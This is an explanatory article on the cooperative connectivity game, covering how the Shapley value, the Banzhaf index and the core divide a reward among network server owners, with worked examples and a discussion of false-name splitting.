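# Sharing the reward for keeping a communication network connected: the connectivity game

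## The question and the game theory it needs

The connectivity game comes from cooperative game theory, which studies people or firms that can form groups and make binding agreements. It models a computer network in which certain important servers must be able to reach one another through servers that belong to separate, self-interested owners. *Power and Stability in Connectivity Games* (Bachrach, Rosenschein and Porat, 2008) introduced the game as a way to find a network's weak points. *Sharing Rewards in Cooperative Connectivity Games* (Bachrach, Porat and Rosenschein, 2013) gave a fuller account of how the owners might divide a payment.

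The payment comes from a principal, the usual term in economics for someone who pays others to do something. The principal offers one fixed reward if the important servers stay in contact. The agents are the owners, who have one server each. A single server is usually not enough to connect the important ones, so the agents have to cooperate. The principal pays them as a group and lets them decide how to divide the reward.

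An example with three agents shows why dividing the reward is awkward. The important servers are s and t, and the agents are x, y and z. Server s is linked only to x, x is also linked to y and z, and y and z are each linked to t. A message from s to t therefore has to pass through x and then through either y or z.

What is a *fair* share of the reward for each agent? Agent x supplies something that nobody else can, so x has a claim to more than y or z. It is not obvious how much more x should get, or what y deserves when z could do the same job.

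A division that all the agents consider fair can still break down. Suppose they agree to give x half of the reward and y and z a quarter each. Agents x and z can connect s and t without y. Together they receive three quarters of the reward under the agreement, but if they dropped y they could split all of it and both be better off.

An administrator who can protect only one server from breakdown also needs to know which server matters most to the connection. In this network it is plainly x, but nobody can find the answer just by looking at a diagram when a network has hundreds of servers and many alternative routes.

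Game theorists use different tools for these problems. To assess fairness and importance, they use the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which average an agent's contribution over many possible groups. To assess stability, they use the core, which is the set of divisions of the reward that no group could improve on by leaving.

### Graphs, paths and connected sets

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that each join two vertices. In the connectivity game, the vertices are servers and the edges are the links between them. An agent controls its own vertex and every edge that ends there, so when x withdraws, the network also loses the links from x to s, y and z.

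A path is a sequence of vertices in which each vertex has an edge to the next. For example, s, x, y, t is a path, but s, y, t is not, because no edge joins s and y. A set of vertices is connected if every two of its members have a path between them that stays inside the set. The set {s, x, y, t} is connected, but {s, y, z, t} is not, because it leaves out x, the only neighbour of s.

In this game, the important servers must be able to reach one another, but the group of agents as a whole need not be connected. A server that links to none of the others can belong to the group without changing its reward.

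Some results hold only for trees. A tree is a graph with exactly one path between any two vertices, or equivalently, a connected graph with no cycles. The three-agent network is not a tree, because x, y, t and z form a cycle. Without z, it would be a tree, because it would be a line from s through x and y to t.

### Coalitions and what they can earn

A coalition is any set of agents, including the empty set and the grand coalition, which contains every agent. A group of n agents can form 2^n coalitions, so x, y and z can form eight. The value function, v, gives the total each coalition could earn on its own. For example, v({x, y}) = 1 because x and y can connect s and t, but v({y, z}) = 0 because y and z cannot.

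One number per coalition is enough only because the reward is transferable, meaning that the members can split it in any proportions, as they could with money. The value v({x, y}) is 1 whether agents x and y divide their reward evenly or nine to one.

A game is simple if every coalition is worth either 1 or 0. A value of 1 represents the whole reward, so if the principal pays 10,000 dollars, a share of 0.3 is 3,000 dollars. A coalition worth 1 is a winning coalition, and the others lose. An agent is critical in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that agent. The eight coalitions of the small network are as follows.

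| Coalition | Value | Critical agents |
|---|---|---|
| nobody, or any one agent alone | 0 | none |
| y and z | 0 | none |
| x and y | 1 | x and y |
| x and z | 1 | x and z |
| x, y and z | 1 | x |

Agent y is critical when x is its only partner, but not once z joins. Whether y is critical therefore depends on the coalition, so measuring its importance with a single number requires choosing how to average over coalitions. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index differ in how they take this average.

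Agent x is critical in every winning coalition. An agent who belongs to every winning coalition is a veto agent, because the others cannot win without that agent.

The connectivity game is also monotone, which means that a winning coalition still wins after other agents join it. Adding a server never closes a route, so if {x, y} wins, {x, y, z} wins too. Monotonicity means that we can confirm x is a veto agent just by checking that {y, z} loses, because every smaller coalition without x must then lose too.

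An imputation is a division of the whole reward in which no agent gets less than it could earn alone. Here the payments p_x, p_y and p_z must add up to v({x, y, z}) = 1, and each must be at least the value of that agent's one-member coalition, which is 0. Payments of one half, one quarter and one quarter form an imputation, but one half, one quarter and nothing do not, because a quarter of the reward goes unpaid. Bachrach and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any division that adds up to the full reward, and treat individual rationality, the condition that no agent gets less than it could earn alone, as a separate requirement.

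That condition applies only to agents acting alone. When the reward is divided into a half and two quarters, no agent would do better alone, but x and z would do better as a pair.

### From voting power to computer networks

The tools for measuring an agent's importance come from the study of voting, where a member's number of votes can be a poor measure of their influence. The American lawyer John Banzhaf analysed a version of the county board of Nassau, New York, in which six members held 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes and a motion needed 16. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion. The other three had five votes in total, too few to bring even a member with nine votes to 16, so their votes never affected the outcome.

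Several people worked out how to measure this, mostly without knowing of one another. In *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) trace the first scientific treatment to the geneticist Lionel Penrose, who in 1946 measured a voter's power by the chance of being decisive when everyone else votes at random. Almost no one followed up his work. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley defined his value for cooperative games in 1953. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) applied it to simple games, including the United States Congress. Banzhaf proposed a measure close to Penrose's in 1965, after the Supreme Court had ruled that citizens' votes should be worth the same as far as possible. He counted the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the result by changing sides. The sociologist James Coleman developed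 related measures in 1971, apparently unaware of Banzhaf's work.

Dubey and Shapley (1979) explain in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* that the Banzhaf index depends on the number of ways a voter can swing the outcome, while the Shapley-Shubik index depends on the number of orders of support in which the voter is pivotal.

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the technical difference reflected a deeper confusion between two meanings of power. One is influence over what a group decides, which is what Penrose and Banzhaf meant. The other is the share of a fixed prize that a member can expect to collect, which is how Felsenthal and Machover read Shapley and Shubik. Coleman had already objected that the second meaning fits most votes badly, because a bill affects everybody and is not a prize for the winners to split.

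The objection is much weaker in a connectivity game, because the agents have an actual prize to split. The idea of power as influence is also still useful, since an administrator who wants to know which failure would do the most damage is asking about influence rather than payment. Unusually, both meanings apply to the same network, though they need to be kept separate.

The 2008 paper, presented at a multi-agent systems conference in Estoril, Portugal, is mainly about influence. Bachrach and colleagues assumed that servers fail independently and proposed the Banzhaf index as a guide to which ones an administrator should protect. They showed that the index is hard to compute in general networks but easy in trees, and that the core is easy to compute in any network. They mentioned the Shapley value only as an alternative they did not pursue.

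The 2013 journal version devotes much more space to sharing the reward. Bachrach and colleagues added results on the Shapley value and two weaker forms of stability for networks whose core is empty. The ε-core contains the divisions under which no coalition could gain more than a small amount ε by leaving, and the least core is the ε-core for the smallest ε at which such a division exists.

The 2013 paper also corrects a result from the 2008 paper. In a tree, a server on the only route between two important servers is essential, and every winning coalition contains all the essential servers. The 2008 paper gives each essential server a Banzhaf index of 1. The 2013 paper gives it 2^(1−m), where m is the number of essential servers, so each of three essential servers in a line has an index of one quarter. The error seems to come from the 2008 paper's verbal definition, which describes the index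 as a share of the winning coalitions that contain the agent. The paper's formula instead divides by all the coalitions that contain the agent, winning or losing. That formula is the standard one, and the 2013 value is correct.

### What "hard to compute" means

Three agents can form only eight coalitions, which fit in a small table, but fifty agents can form about 10^15, too many to inspect one by one. Determining whether a faster method exists requires complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work grows with the size of the input.

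A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Checking whether a coalition wins takes polynomial time. One deletes the absent agents' servers, then follows the remaining links from one important server to see whether they lead to all the other important servers.

The class NP contains yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that one can check in polynomial time. In the vertex cover problem, for example, one must decide whether a given graph has a set of at most t vertices that touches every edge. One can quickly check a proposed set, but finding one may take very long. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. To prove that a new problem is hard, researchers usually give a reduction, a procedure that turns any instance of a known hard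 problem into an instance of the new one.

For problems in coNP, a "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. Suppose someone asks whether a proposed division is safe, meaning that no coalition could gain more than a tenth of the reward by leaving. A single coalition that could gain more proves that the answer is no, but proving a "yes" seems to require checking every coalition. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest problems in coNP.

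The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems, and #P-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since the count gives the answer, and Bachrach and colleagues note that it may be harder. In the connectivity game, for example, finding a winning coalition is trivial because the grand coalition wins if any coalition does, but counting the coalitions in which a given agent is critical is #P-complete.

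All these labels rest on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes the question intuitively as whether everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed it as unsolved in late November 2026. If the two classes differ, no polynomial-time method can solve every instance of an NP-hard, coNP-complete or #P-complete problem exactly. Fast methods could still give exact answers on special networks such as trees, and good estimates on the rest.

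## How a network becomes a game

The network of x, y and z has two kinds of server, the important ones and the ones that agents own. The full model of Bachrach and colleagues adds a third kind and places each vertex of the graph in exactly one of three sets. The primary vertices are the important servers, which must all be able to reach one another. They always work, and no player owns them. Each standard vertex belongs to one agent, and these agents are the players. The backbone vertices never fail, perhaps because of heavy maintenance and backup equipment. No player owns them, and any coalition may use them.

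Write V_p, V_b and V_s for the primary, backbone and standard vertices, and V(C) for the standard vertices that belong to the members of a coalition C. The coalition can send messages through its own servers, the backbone servers and the primary servers. A set of vertices *fully connects* V_p if every two primary vertices have a path between them that stays inside the set. The value function is then:

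v(C) = 1 if V(C) ∪ V_b ∪ V_p fully connects V_p, and v(C) = 0 otherwise.

The definition allows some trivial networks. With only one primary server, every coalition wins, including the empty one. If the primary servers cannot reach one another even when every agent cooperates, every coalition loses. From here on, we assume that the grand coalition wins and the empty coalition loses.

To find a coalition's value, one deletes the absent agents' servers and searches the links that remain. Bachrach and colleagues search between every pair of primary servers, but a single search from any primary server is enough, because if it can reach all the others, any two of them can reach each other through it. The number of steps in this search grows in proportion to the number of servers and links. Their written version of the test mistakenly keeps only the coalition's servers and the backbone. Taken literally,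 it would delete every link to a primary server, and no coalition would ever win. Their definition of the game correctly keeps the primary servers.

Because a connectivity game is monotone, it has a short description: a list of its minimal winning coalitions, which are the winning coalitions that would lose if any single member left. Valentiner and Volić (2025) point out in *The Topology of Simple Games* that this list determines the whole game, since a coalition wins exactly when it contains a coalition on the list.

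### Three small networks

Example A has two primary servers, s and t, and four agents, a, b, c and d. Server s links only to agent a. From there, one route to t goes through b, and the other goes through c and then d. A coalition wins if it contains agent a and either b or both c and d.

Example B has the same graph, but a is now a backbone server. An administrator can make this change by spending enough on the server to guarantee that it never fails. The players are now b, c and d. Agent b can win alone, and c and d can win together.

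Example C is a ring of six servers, linked in the order 1, e, 2, f, 3, g and back to 1. Servers 1, 2 and 3 are primary, and e, f and g each belong to a different agent. A single agent connects two of the primary servers but leaves the third cut off. Any two agents connect all three and so win. With e and f, for instance, server 1 reaches server 3 through server 2.

| Network | Agents | Minimal winning coalitions | Winning coalitions |
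|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | a, b, c, d | {a, b} and {a, c, d} | 5 of 16 |
| Example B | b, c, d | {b} and {c, d} | 5 of 8 |
| Example C | e, f, g | {e, f}, {f, g} and {e, g} | 4 of 8 |

The first two games combine simpler ones. Valentiner and Volić define the *sum* of two games, in which a coalition wins if it wins at least one of them, and the *product', in which it must win both. They compare the sum to a legislature where either chamber can pass a law, and the product to one where both must approve it. In a network with two primary servers, parallel routes give a sum and consecutive stages give a product. Example B is the sum of a game in which a coalition needs b to win and one in which it needs both c and d. Example A is the product of that sum and a game in which a coalition needs a to win.

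Example C cannot be split in this way. With three agents, one of the two parts would have to be a single agent, who would either win alone (in a sum) or be a veto agent (in a product), and Example C has no agent of either kind. Game theorists call this game the three-player majority game. *Cooperative Games* (Manea, 2017) presents it without a network, as a game in which any two of three people can decide how all three share one unit of output.

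Example C also needs its third primary server. Suppose a network with only s and t as primary servers had three agents, and any two of them could win but none could alone. In each pair, one agent would have to reach s without the other's help, and the other would have to reach t. No agent could reach both, since it would then win alone. But with three agents and only two primary servers, two of the agents would have to reach the same one, and that pair would lose.

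Each of the three games is equivalent to a committee vote. In Example A, the members have 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 5 to pass. In Example B, the members have 2, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 2. In Example C, three members have 1 vote each, and a motion needs 2.

Other connectivity games cannot be represented by such a vote. Suppose there are two separate routes from s to t, one through agents 1 and 2 and the other through agents 3 and 4. Valentiner and Volić show that no assignment of votes reproduces the winning coalitions. {1, 2} and {3, 4} both win, so the four agents together would need at least twice the number of votes required to win. But {1, 3} and {2, 4} both lose because neither completes a route, so the four would also need to have fewer than twice that number.

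### What the model assumes

The value function is simple because the model leaves a lot out. Later researchers have changed some of its assumptions, for example by giving the agents links instead of servers, adding costs, or letting agents fail.

In the basic game, an agent loses nothing by letting others use its server. If running each server cost a tenth of the reward, {a, b} in Example A would be left with 0.8 and {a, c, d} with 0.7, so the game would no longer be simple. Bachrach and colleagues argue that zero cost suits a network that already exists, which they contrast with games in which agents decide which links to build and have to pay for them. This is a good reason to ignore construction costs but a weaker one to ignore running costs, since a server that carries other people's messages still uses power and capacity. The assumption is most reasonable when the reward is large compared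 with the running costs.

Information is complete, meaning every agent knows the whole graph, who owns each server and how large the reward is. Bachrach and colleagues contrast this with models of buying a path through a network, where the problem is to get owners to report their true costs. Missing information could change the bargaining considerably. If the agents in Example A did not know about the link between c and d, they would think b was as indispensable as a.

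The model also gives each agent exactly one server. Changing who owns the servers can change the game even when the graph stays the same. If a single firm owned both c and d in Example A, there would be three players, and a would need either b or the firm, as in the game of x, y and z. The firm would be in the same position as b, whereas in Example A c and d can replace b only together.

A coalition that connects only some of the servers earns nothing. In Example C, agent e alone connects servers 1 and 2, but its value is zero because server 3 is still cut off. The principal also does not pay extra for a spare route. In Example A, the grand coalition and {a, b} are both worth 1, even though only the grand coalition could keep s and t connected if b failed.

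Cooperative game theory also assumes that agreements are binding. In Example A, if a and b agree to split the reward evenly, b cannot collect the money and then refuse to hand over half. In non-cooperative game theory, the other main branch of the subject, players can rely only on self-enforcing agreements (Serrano, 2007, *Cooperative Games*). The cooperative approach leaves out how the agents negotiate and enforce a deal, so its conclusions do not depend on those details.

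The last assumption is that primary servers never fail and can relay messages for one another. Bachrach and colleagues suggest two variants. In the first, primary servers can fail, for example because attackers target them, and a coalition only has to connect those that still work. In the second, primary servers can send and receive messages but cannot relay them. They report that most of their results hold in both variants.

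Changing the assumptions about primary servers can still turn a particular network into a very different game. If primary servers cannot relay, server 1 in Example C can reach server 3 only through g, and the other two pairs likewise depend on e and f. Every agent is then a veto agent, and only the grand coalition wins. If primary servers can fail and server 2 does, g is the only agent who matters, because it alone can connect servers 1 and 3. The ban on relaying does not affect Examples A and B, since their only primary servers are the two ends of the route.

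### Two winning coalitions and one reward

The most troublesome assumption is that a coalition can collect its full value if it leaves. In Example B, {b} and {c, d} can each connect s and t without the other, so the value function assigns 1 to each, but the grand coalition is also worth only 1. If the principal needs one working network and has one reward to give, the two coalitions cannot both collect it.

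Valentiner and Volić call a game *proper* if the agents outside a winning coalition cannot also win, and improper otherwise. According to *The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (2008), a game is improper exactly when two of its minimal winning coalitions have no member in common. Example B is improper because {b} and {c, d} do not overlap. Example A is proper because every winning coalition contains a, and any game with a veto agent is proper for the same reason. Example C has no veto agent but is still proper, since any two pairs of its agents share a member.

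Improper games raise a problem for the usual practice of giving each coalition a fixed value. Serrano notes that this practice implicitly assumes that outsiders cannot stop a coalition from obtaining its value. With a single reward, c and d might stop b. Manea also writes that the usual solution concepts have attractive interpretations only for *cohesive* games, in which the grand coalition can always do at least as well for every agent as any division into smaller groups. If b and {c, d} could each collect a full reward in Example B, the grand coalition could not match that, because it has only one reward to share.

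Bachrach and colleagues describe the reward in two ways, which leaves unclear who would be paid. In 2008, they described it as promised to "any coalition" that connects the primary servers, which suggests that the principal might have to pay twice. In 2013, they described it as promised to the entire group of agents, which fits a single payment.

Suppose first that every winning coalition collects a reward. *Coalition Structures in Weighted Voting Games*, by Elkind, Chalkiadakis and Jennings, studies this case using a vote equivalent to Example B. In network terms, its solution is for b to work alone and receive 1, while c and d work together and receive a half each. No agent has a reason to move, because b already has as much as any coalition can earn, and c and d share a full reward together but would earn nothing separately. The grand coalition would collect only one reward instead of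 two.

This makes good sense in their setting, where each winning coalition can complete its own task, but less sense for a principal who wants only one connection between s and t. A second connection is useful mainly as a backup, and a principal who wants a backup could offer a reward for each separate path.

If there is only one reward, how much b can gain by leaving depends on what c and d do and on whom the principal chooses. In *k-Prize Weighted Voting Games*, Lee, Hyland and colleagues (2023) analyse a related game in which coalitions compete for a limited number of prizes. The coalition with the most votes takes the largest prize, and a fixed order settles ties. Agents who consider leaving assume that everyone else will regroup to block them if possible.

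The table applies the same cautious assumption to Example B, comparing the original value function with what each coalition could be sure of receiving if there were one reward. When both routes are on offer, the principal might prefer b, might prefer c and d, or might have a preference the agents do not know.

| Coalition | Every winner collects | One reward, b preferred | One reward, c and d preferred | One reward, preference unknown |
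|---|---|---|---|---|
| c alone or d alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c and d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b and c, or b and d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b, c and d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the principal prefers b, b can demand the whole reward, because c and d have no credible alternative. If the principal prefers c and d, any two agents together can be sure of winning but no agent can be sure of it alone, as in Example C. If the preference is unknown, b can be certain of payment only by joining with c or d, which is the game of x, y and z. The same graph produces four different games. The model gives no basis for choosing among the last three, because the reward is fixed and both routes work equally well for the principal.

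Bachrach and colleagues keep the original value function, so they count both b's threat to leave and the threat by c and d in full. This choice affects stability only in improper games. In a proper game, a winning coalition that leaves faces no rival, because the agents left behind cannot connect the primary servers.

The difficulty also disappears when the question is which servers might fail. Then v({b}) = 1 means s and t stay connected if, of the agents' servers, only b still works, and v({c, d}) = 1 means they stay connected if only c and d still work. These are different states of the same network, so they cannot occur at the same time, and neither involves a claim on the reward.

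## Fair shares: the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index both average an agent's contribution over coalitions, but they give the coalitions different weights.

### Two ways to average

To find the Shapley value, imagine the agents arriving one at a time, and consider every possible order. The group is empty and losing at the start and complete and winning at the end, and because the game is monotone it never goes back to losing. So in each order exactly one agent turns a losing coalition into a winning one. An agent's Shapley value is the share of orders in which it is that agent. For agent i in a game with n agents,

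φ_i(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The last bracket is 1 if i makes S win and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before i.

Example A has 24 orders. Agent c completes the connection only if a and d have arrived and b has not, which happens in two orders: a, d, c, b and d, a, c, b. Its Shapley value is therefore 2/24, or 1/12, and d's is the same. Agent b completes the connection if the agents before it are {a}, {a, c} or {a, d}. Each case occurs in two orders, so b gets 6/24, or 3/12. In the other 14 orders a completes the connection, which gives it 7/12.

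The Banzhaf index does without the orders and gives every coalition the same weight:

β_i(v) = [1 / 2^(n−1)] × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Each agent in Example A belongs to eight coalitions. The winning coalitions are {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} and the grand coalition. Agent a is critical in all five, so its Banzhaf index is 5/8. Agent b is critical in {a, b}, {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, so its index is 3/8. Agents c and d are critical only in {a, c, d}, so each has an index of 1/8.

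The Shapley value in Example B is an average over the six orders in which the three agents can join. Agent c completes the connection only in the order d, c, b, and d only in the order c, d, b, so b completes it in the other four. For the Banzhaf index, b is critical in three of the four coalitions that contain it, and c and d are critical in one each.

| Network | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Banzhaf index rescaled to sum to 1 |
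|---|---|---|---|
| Example A (a, b, c, d) | 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 | 5/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Example B (b, c, d) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Example C (e, f, g) | 1/3 each | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |

The Shapley values for Example B rest on the assumption that every winning coalition can collect a reward. If there were only one reward, b would get everything if the principal preferred b, and each agent would get a third if the principal preferred c and d. If nobody knew the preference, the game would be the same as the one with x, y and z, and the shares would again be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

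These last shares match the ones in the table because the two games are duals, meaning that a coalition wins in one exactly when it can stop everyone else from winning in the other. In Example B, b can stop the others with either c or d, just as x can win with either y or z. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, calls an index self-dual if it always gives a game and its dual the same numbers. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index are both self-dual, so they give an agent as much credit for being able to disconnect the primary servers as for being able to connect them.

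### The Shapley axioms as claims about fairness

Real servers do not join a network in random order, so the arrival story is a weak reason to call these shares fair. The usual argument is that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies certain axioms, which in modern accounts are efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. Shapley used only three, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, because his version of efficiency already covered null players.

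Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the value of the grand coalition, which here is the whole reward. The Shapley value satisfies this axiom because exactly one agent completes the connection in each ordering of the agents. Neyman, Dubey and Weber, who worked out which rules become possible without efficiency, still call it a natural requirement for fair division. The axiom is hard to object to in a connectivity game, since any money the agents left unclaimed would go back to the principal.

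Symmetry requires equal pay for agents who make the same difference to every coalition. In Example A, c and d are symmetric because adding c to a coalition that has neither of them always has the same effect as adding d. Equal pay is fair as long as the value function includes everything that matters, so here it depends on the assumption that the agents have no costs. If d's server cost twice as much to run as c's, the value function would be the same and d would still get 1/12.

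A null player is an agent who never changes the value of any coalition, and the third axiom gives such an agent nothing. If Example A had a fifth server, linked only to a, no message between s and t would have to pass through it. Bachrach and colleagues accept that such a server should earn no reward, but not everyone agrees that non-contributors should get nothing. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) discusses the egalitarian Shapley values, which divide part of the reward equally and the rest by the Shapley value. If a fifth of the reward were divided equally, the useless server would earn 4% of the total. That may suit a society that wants to support all its members, but in a network it would reward people for adding useless servers.

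Additivity concerns two games with the same agents. Suppose a second principal offers a reward for connecting a different pair of servers in the same network. Under additivity, an agent's pay for the two jobs together must equal the sum of its pay for each. This is reasonable if the jobs are independent, but it stops the agents from taking the overall division into account. They could not, for instance, give c more of the new reward because it got so little of the old one.

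### From additivity to transfer

Additivity also has the technical problem that it does not restrict rules defined only for simple games. Adding the values of two simple games makes the grand coalition worth 2, so the result is not a simple game. (This is ordinary addition, unlike the sum of Valentiner and Volić, in which no coalition is worth more than 1.) The other three axioms alone allow far too many rules. Example A has no null players and only one symmetric pair, c and d, so these axioms allow any division that pays c and d equally, such as 0.1 each to a and b and 0.4 each to c and d.

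Shapley had asked whether axioms could single out a value using only simple games. Pradeep Dubey showed in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, published in 1975, that they could. He replaced additivity with what is now called the transfer axiom:

φ(v ∨ w) + φ(v ∧ w) = φ(v) + φ(w).

A coalition wins v ∨ w if it wins v or w, and it wins v ∧ w if it wins both. If v and w are simple games, then so are v ∨ w and v ∧ w.

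Example A shows how the axiom works. Let v be the game in which a coalition needs a and b to win, and w the game in which it needs a, c and d. A coalition wins in Example A if it wins either v or w, so Example A is v ∨ w. In v ∧ w, a coalition must win both games, so it needs all four agents. Every agent is either necessary or null in each of v, w and v ∧ w, so efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom already determine the shares in these games.

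| Game | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v: a and b needed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| w: a, c and d needed | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| v ∧ w: all four needed | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| v ∨ w: Example A | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Adding the shares in v and w and subtracting those in v ∧ w gives the shares in Example A. Agent a's share is 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 7/12. Games with more minimal winning coalitions take more steps, but one can always break them down in the same way, so only one rule satisfies the four axioms.

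The Banzhaf index also satisfies transfer, as Kurz (2018) points out in *Importance in systems with interval decisions*. Agent a's index is 1/2 in v, 1/4 in w and 1/8 in v ∧ w, and 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 5/8, its index in Example A. *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels* (2020) gives the reason, which is that two numbers have the same sum as their maximum and minimum. Applying this to each coalition's values in v and w shows that any measure that is a fixed weighted sum of coalition values satisfies transfer.

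The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index both satisfy additivity and the condition on v ∨ w and v ∧ w. They also agree on symmetry and null players, but differ on efficiency. In a 2013 footnote, Bachrach and colleagues misleadingly wrote that the Shapley value satisfies additivity and that the Banzhaf index, "in contrast", satisfies the condition on v ∨ w and v ∧ w.

Transfer may be just a device that makes the proof work rather than a principle of fairness. Malawski finds it mathematically convenient but without a natural interpretation. Abe repeats a more intuitive version, from a 2005 paper by Dubey and others: if the same coalitions go from losing to winning in two different games, each agent's power changes by the same amount in both. Suppose {a, c, d} becomes a winning coalition and nothing else changes. If a and b were the only necessary agents before, b's share drops from 1/2 to 1/4.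 If all four agents were necessary, b's share drops from 1/4 to 0. In both cases, b loses a quarter of the reward, and a, c and d gain a twelfth each.

This version is easy to understand, but one could reasonably reject it. For example, someone might think that b should lose half of what it had in both cases, although b would then still earn 1/8 in the second case, where it is a null player. Abe shows that if an index is self-dual, transfer has to hold only among games with no veto agent, because self-duality covers the rest. Transfer is still the hardest of the conditions behind the Shapley value to defend on grounds of fairness alone.

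### Why the Banzhaf index does not divide the reward

An agent's Banzhaf index is the chance that it is critical in a random coalition, and these chances need not add up to 1. In Example A they add up to 10/8, so if the principal offered 10,000 dollars and each agent claimed its index as a share, the claims would total 12,500 dollars. For three servers in a line, which have an index of 1/4 each, the claims would total only 7,500 dollars.

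A simple remedy is to divide each number by the total. In Example A this gives shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1 and so divide the whole reward. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, use this rescaled version because they treat an index as a rule for paying people.

After rescaling, an agent's Banzhaf index is no longer its chance of being critical, and it can change just because other agents become critical more or less often. The rescaled index also violates transfer. It equals the Shapley value in v, w and v ∧ w, so transfer would require agent a's index in Example A to be 7/12, but it is 1/2. Aziz and colleagues found that in voting games, a player who takes over another player's votes can lose by it under the rescaled Banzhaf index, but never under the Shapley value.

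Bachrach and colleagues leave the agents to choose an index based on their own notion of fairness. Out of 10,000 dollars, the Shapley value gives agent a about 5,833, b 2,500, and c and d about 833 each. The rescaled Banzhaf index gives a 5,000, b 3,000, and c and d 1,000 each. The agents may find it hard to agree on an index, because a gets more under the Shapley value and the other three get more under the Banzhaf index.

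### When one owner pretends to be two

Suppose the owner of server a in Example A replaces it with two servers in series, a1 and a2, and registers them under different names. Every message must now pass through both. The network can do no more than before, but the game now has five players, and a winning coalition needs a1, a2 and either b or both c and d.

By the same calculation as before, a1 and a2 each get 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/5 = 23/60. Their owner's share rises from 7/12 to 23/30, or from about 58% to 77% of the reward. Agent b's share drops from 1/4 to 2/15, and c's and d's from 1/12 to 1/20 each. The owner could also use more than two servers, and with ten in series would collect about 97%.

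The trick works for any veto agent who does not already get the whole reward. With one server, the owner is paid for the orders in which that server arrives after the others have assembled the rest of a route. If the owner has two servers, only the later one has to arrive after that point, which is more likely.

This is a serious objection to the Shapley value as a measure of fair pay. There is still only one owner to bargain with, and the extra server is, if anything, one more thing that can break. If a1 and a2 had separate owners, either could block the connection, and it might be fair for the two together to get more than a single owner would.

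Aziz and colleagues studied the same problem in voting, where a party might split its votes between two new parties. They proved that in a game with n players, a two-way split can multiply the splitter's Shapley value by at most 2n/(n + 1), and can also reduce it to as little as 2/(n + 1) of the original. These limits apply to the split in Example A because it is equivalent to a dividing its ten votes into five and five in a voting game with votes of 10, 2, 1 and 1 and a quota of 12. With four players, the split can multiply a's share by at most 1.6, and in this example it multiplies it by about 1.31.

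Two of their voting examples can be recast as a line of three servers, where each owner starts with a third of the reward. If one owner replaces its server with two in series, its share rises to a half. If it installs two in parallel instead, its share falls to a sixth, because either server can now replace the other. These are the largest gain and the largest loss that the limits allow for three players.

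Limits of this kind give little protection when the player who splits is already powerful. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) shows that even if several big voters split at once, their combined Shapley value cannot exceed twice their share of the votes. But player a has 10 of the 14 votes, and twice that share is more than the whole reward, so the bound does not limit what a can gain by splitting.

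Aziz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether a voter has any profitable split, which they see as a barrier to manipulation. The barrier is weak in a connectivity game, because the owner of an indispensable server can always profit by adding another server in series and so does not have to search for a split.

Splitting affects the Banzhaf index less, but only before rescaling. After the split, a1 and a2 are each critical in 5 of their 16 coalitions, so their indices add up to 10/16, the same 5/8 that a had before. Aziz and colleagues show that every two-way split in a weighted vote leaves the total unchanged. But when we rescale the indices to divide the reward, the owner's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

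### Can any rule prevent this?

No rule can pay out the whole reward, treat symmetric agents equally, and always prevent an owner from gaining by posing as several agents. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, by Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, proves this with an example that amounts to a line of two servers. Under a rule with the first two properties, each owner must get half. If one owner splits its contribution between two identities, there are three symmetric agents who must each get a third, so that owner now gets two thirds. The proof does not rely on the Shapley value, additivity or transfer.

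van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, reaches a similar result from the other direction. Collusion neutrality means that two agents who agree to act as one keep the same combined share. The Banzhaf index has this property and the Shapley value has efficiency, but no rule can have both and also pay null players nothing. van den Brink shows as well that the only linear rules with both properties divide the reward by weights fixed in advance. Such a rule would pay the agents without regard to what their servers do.

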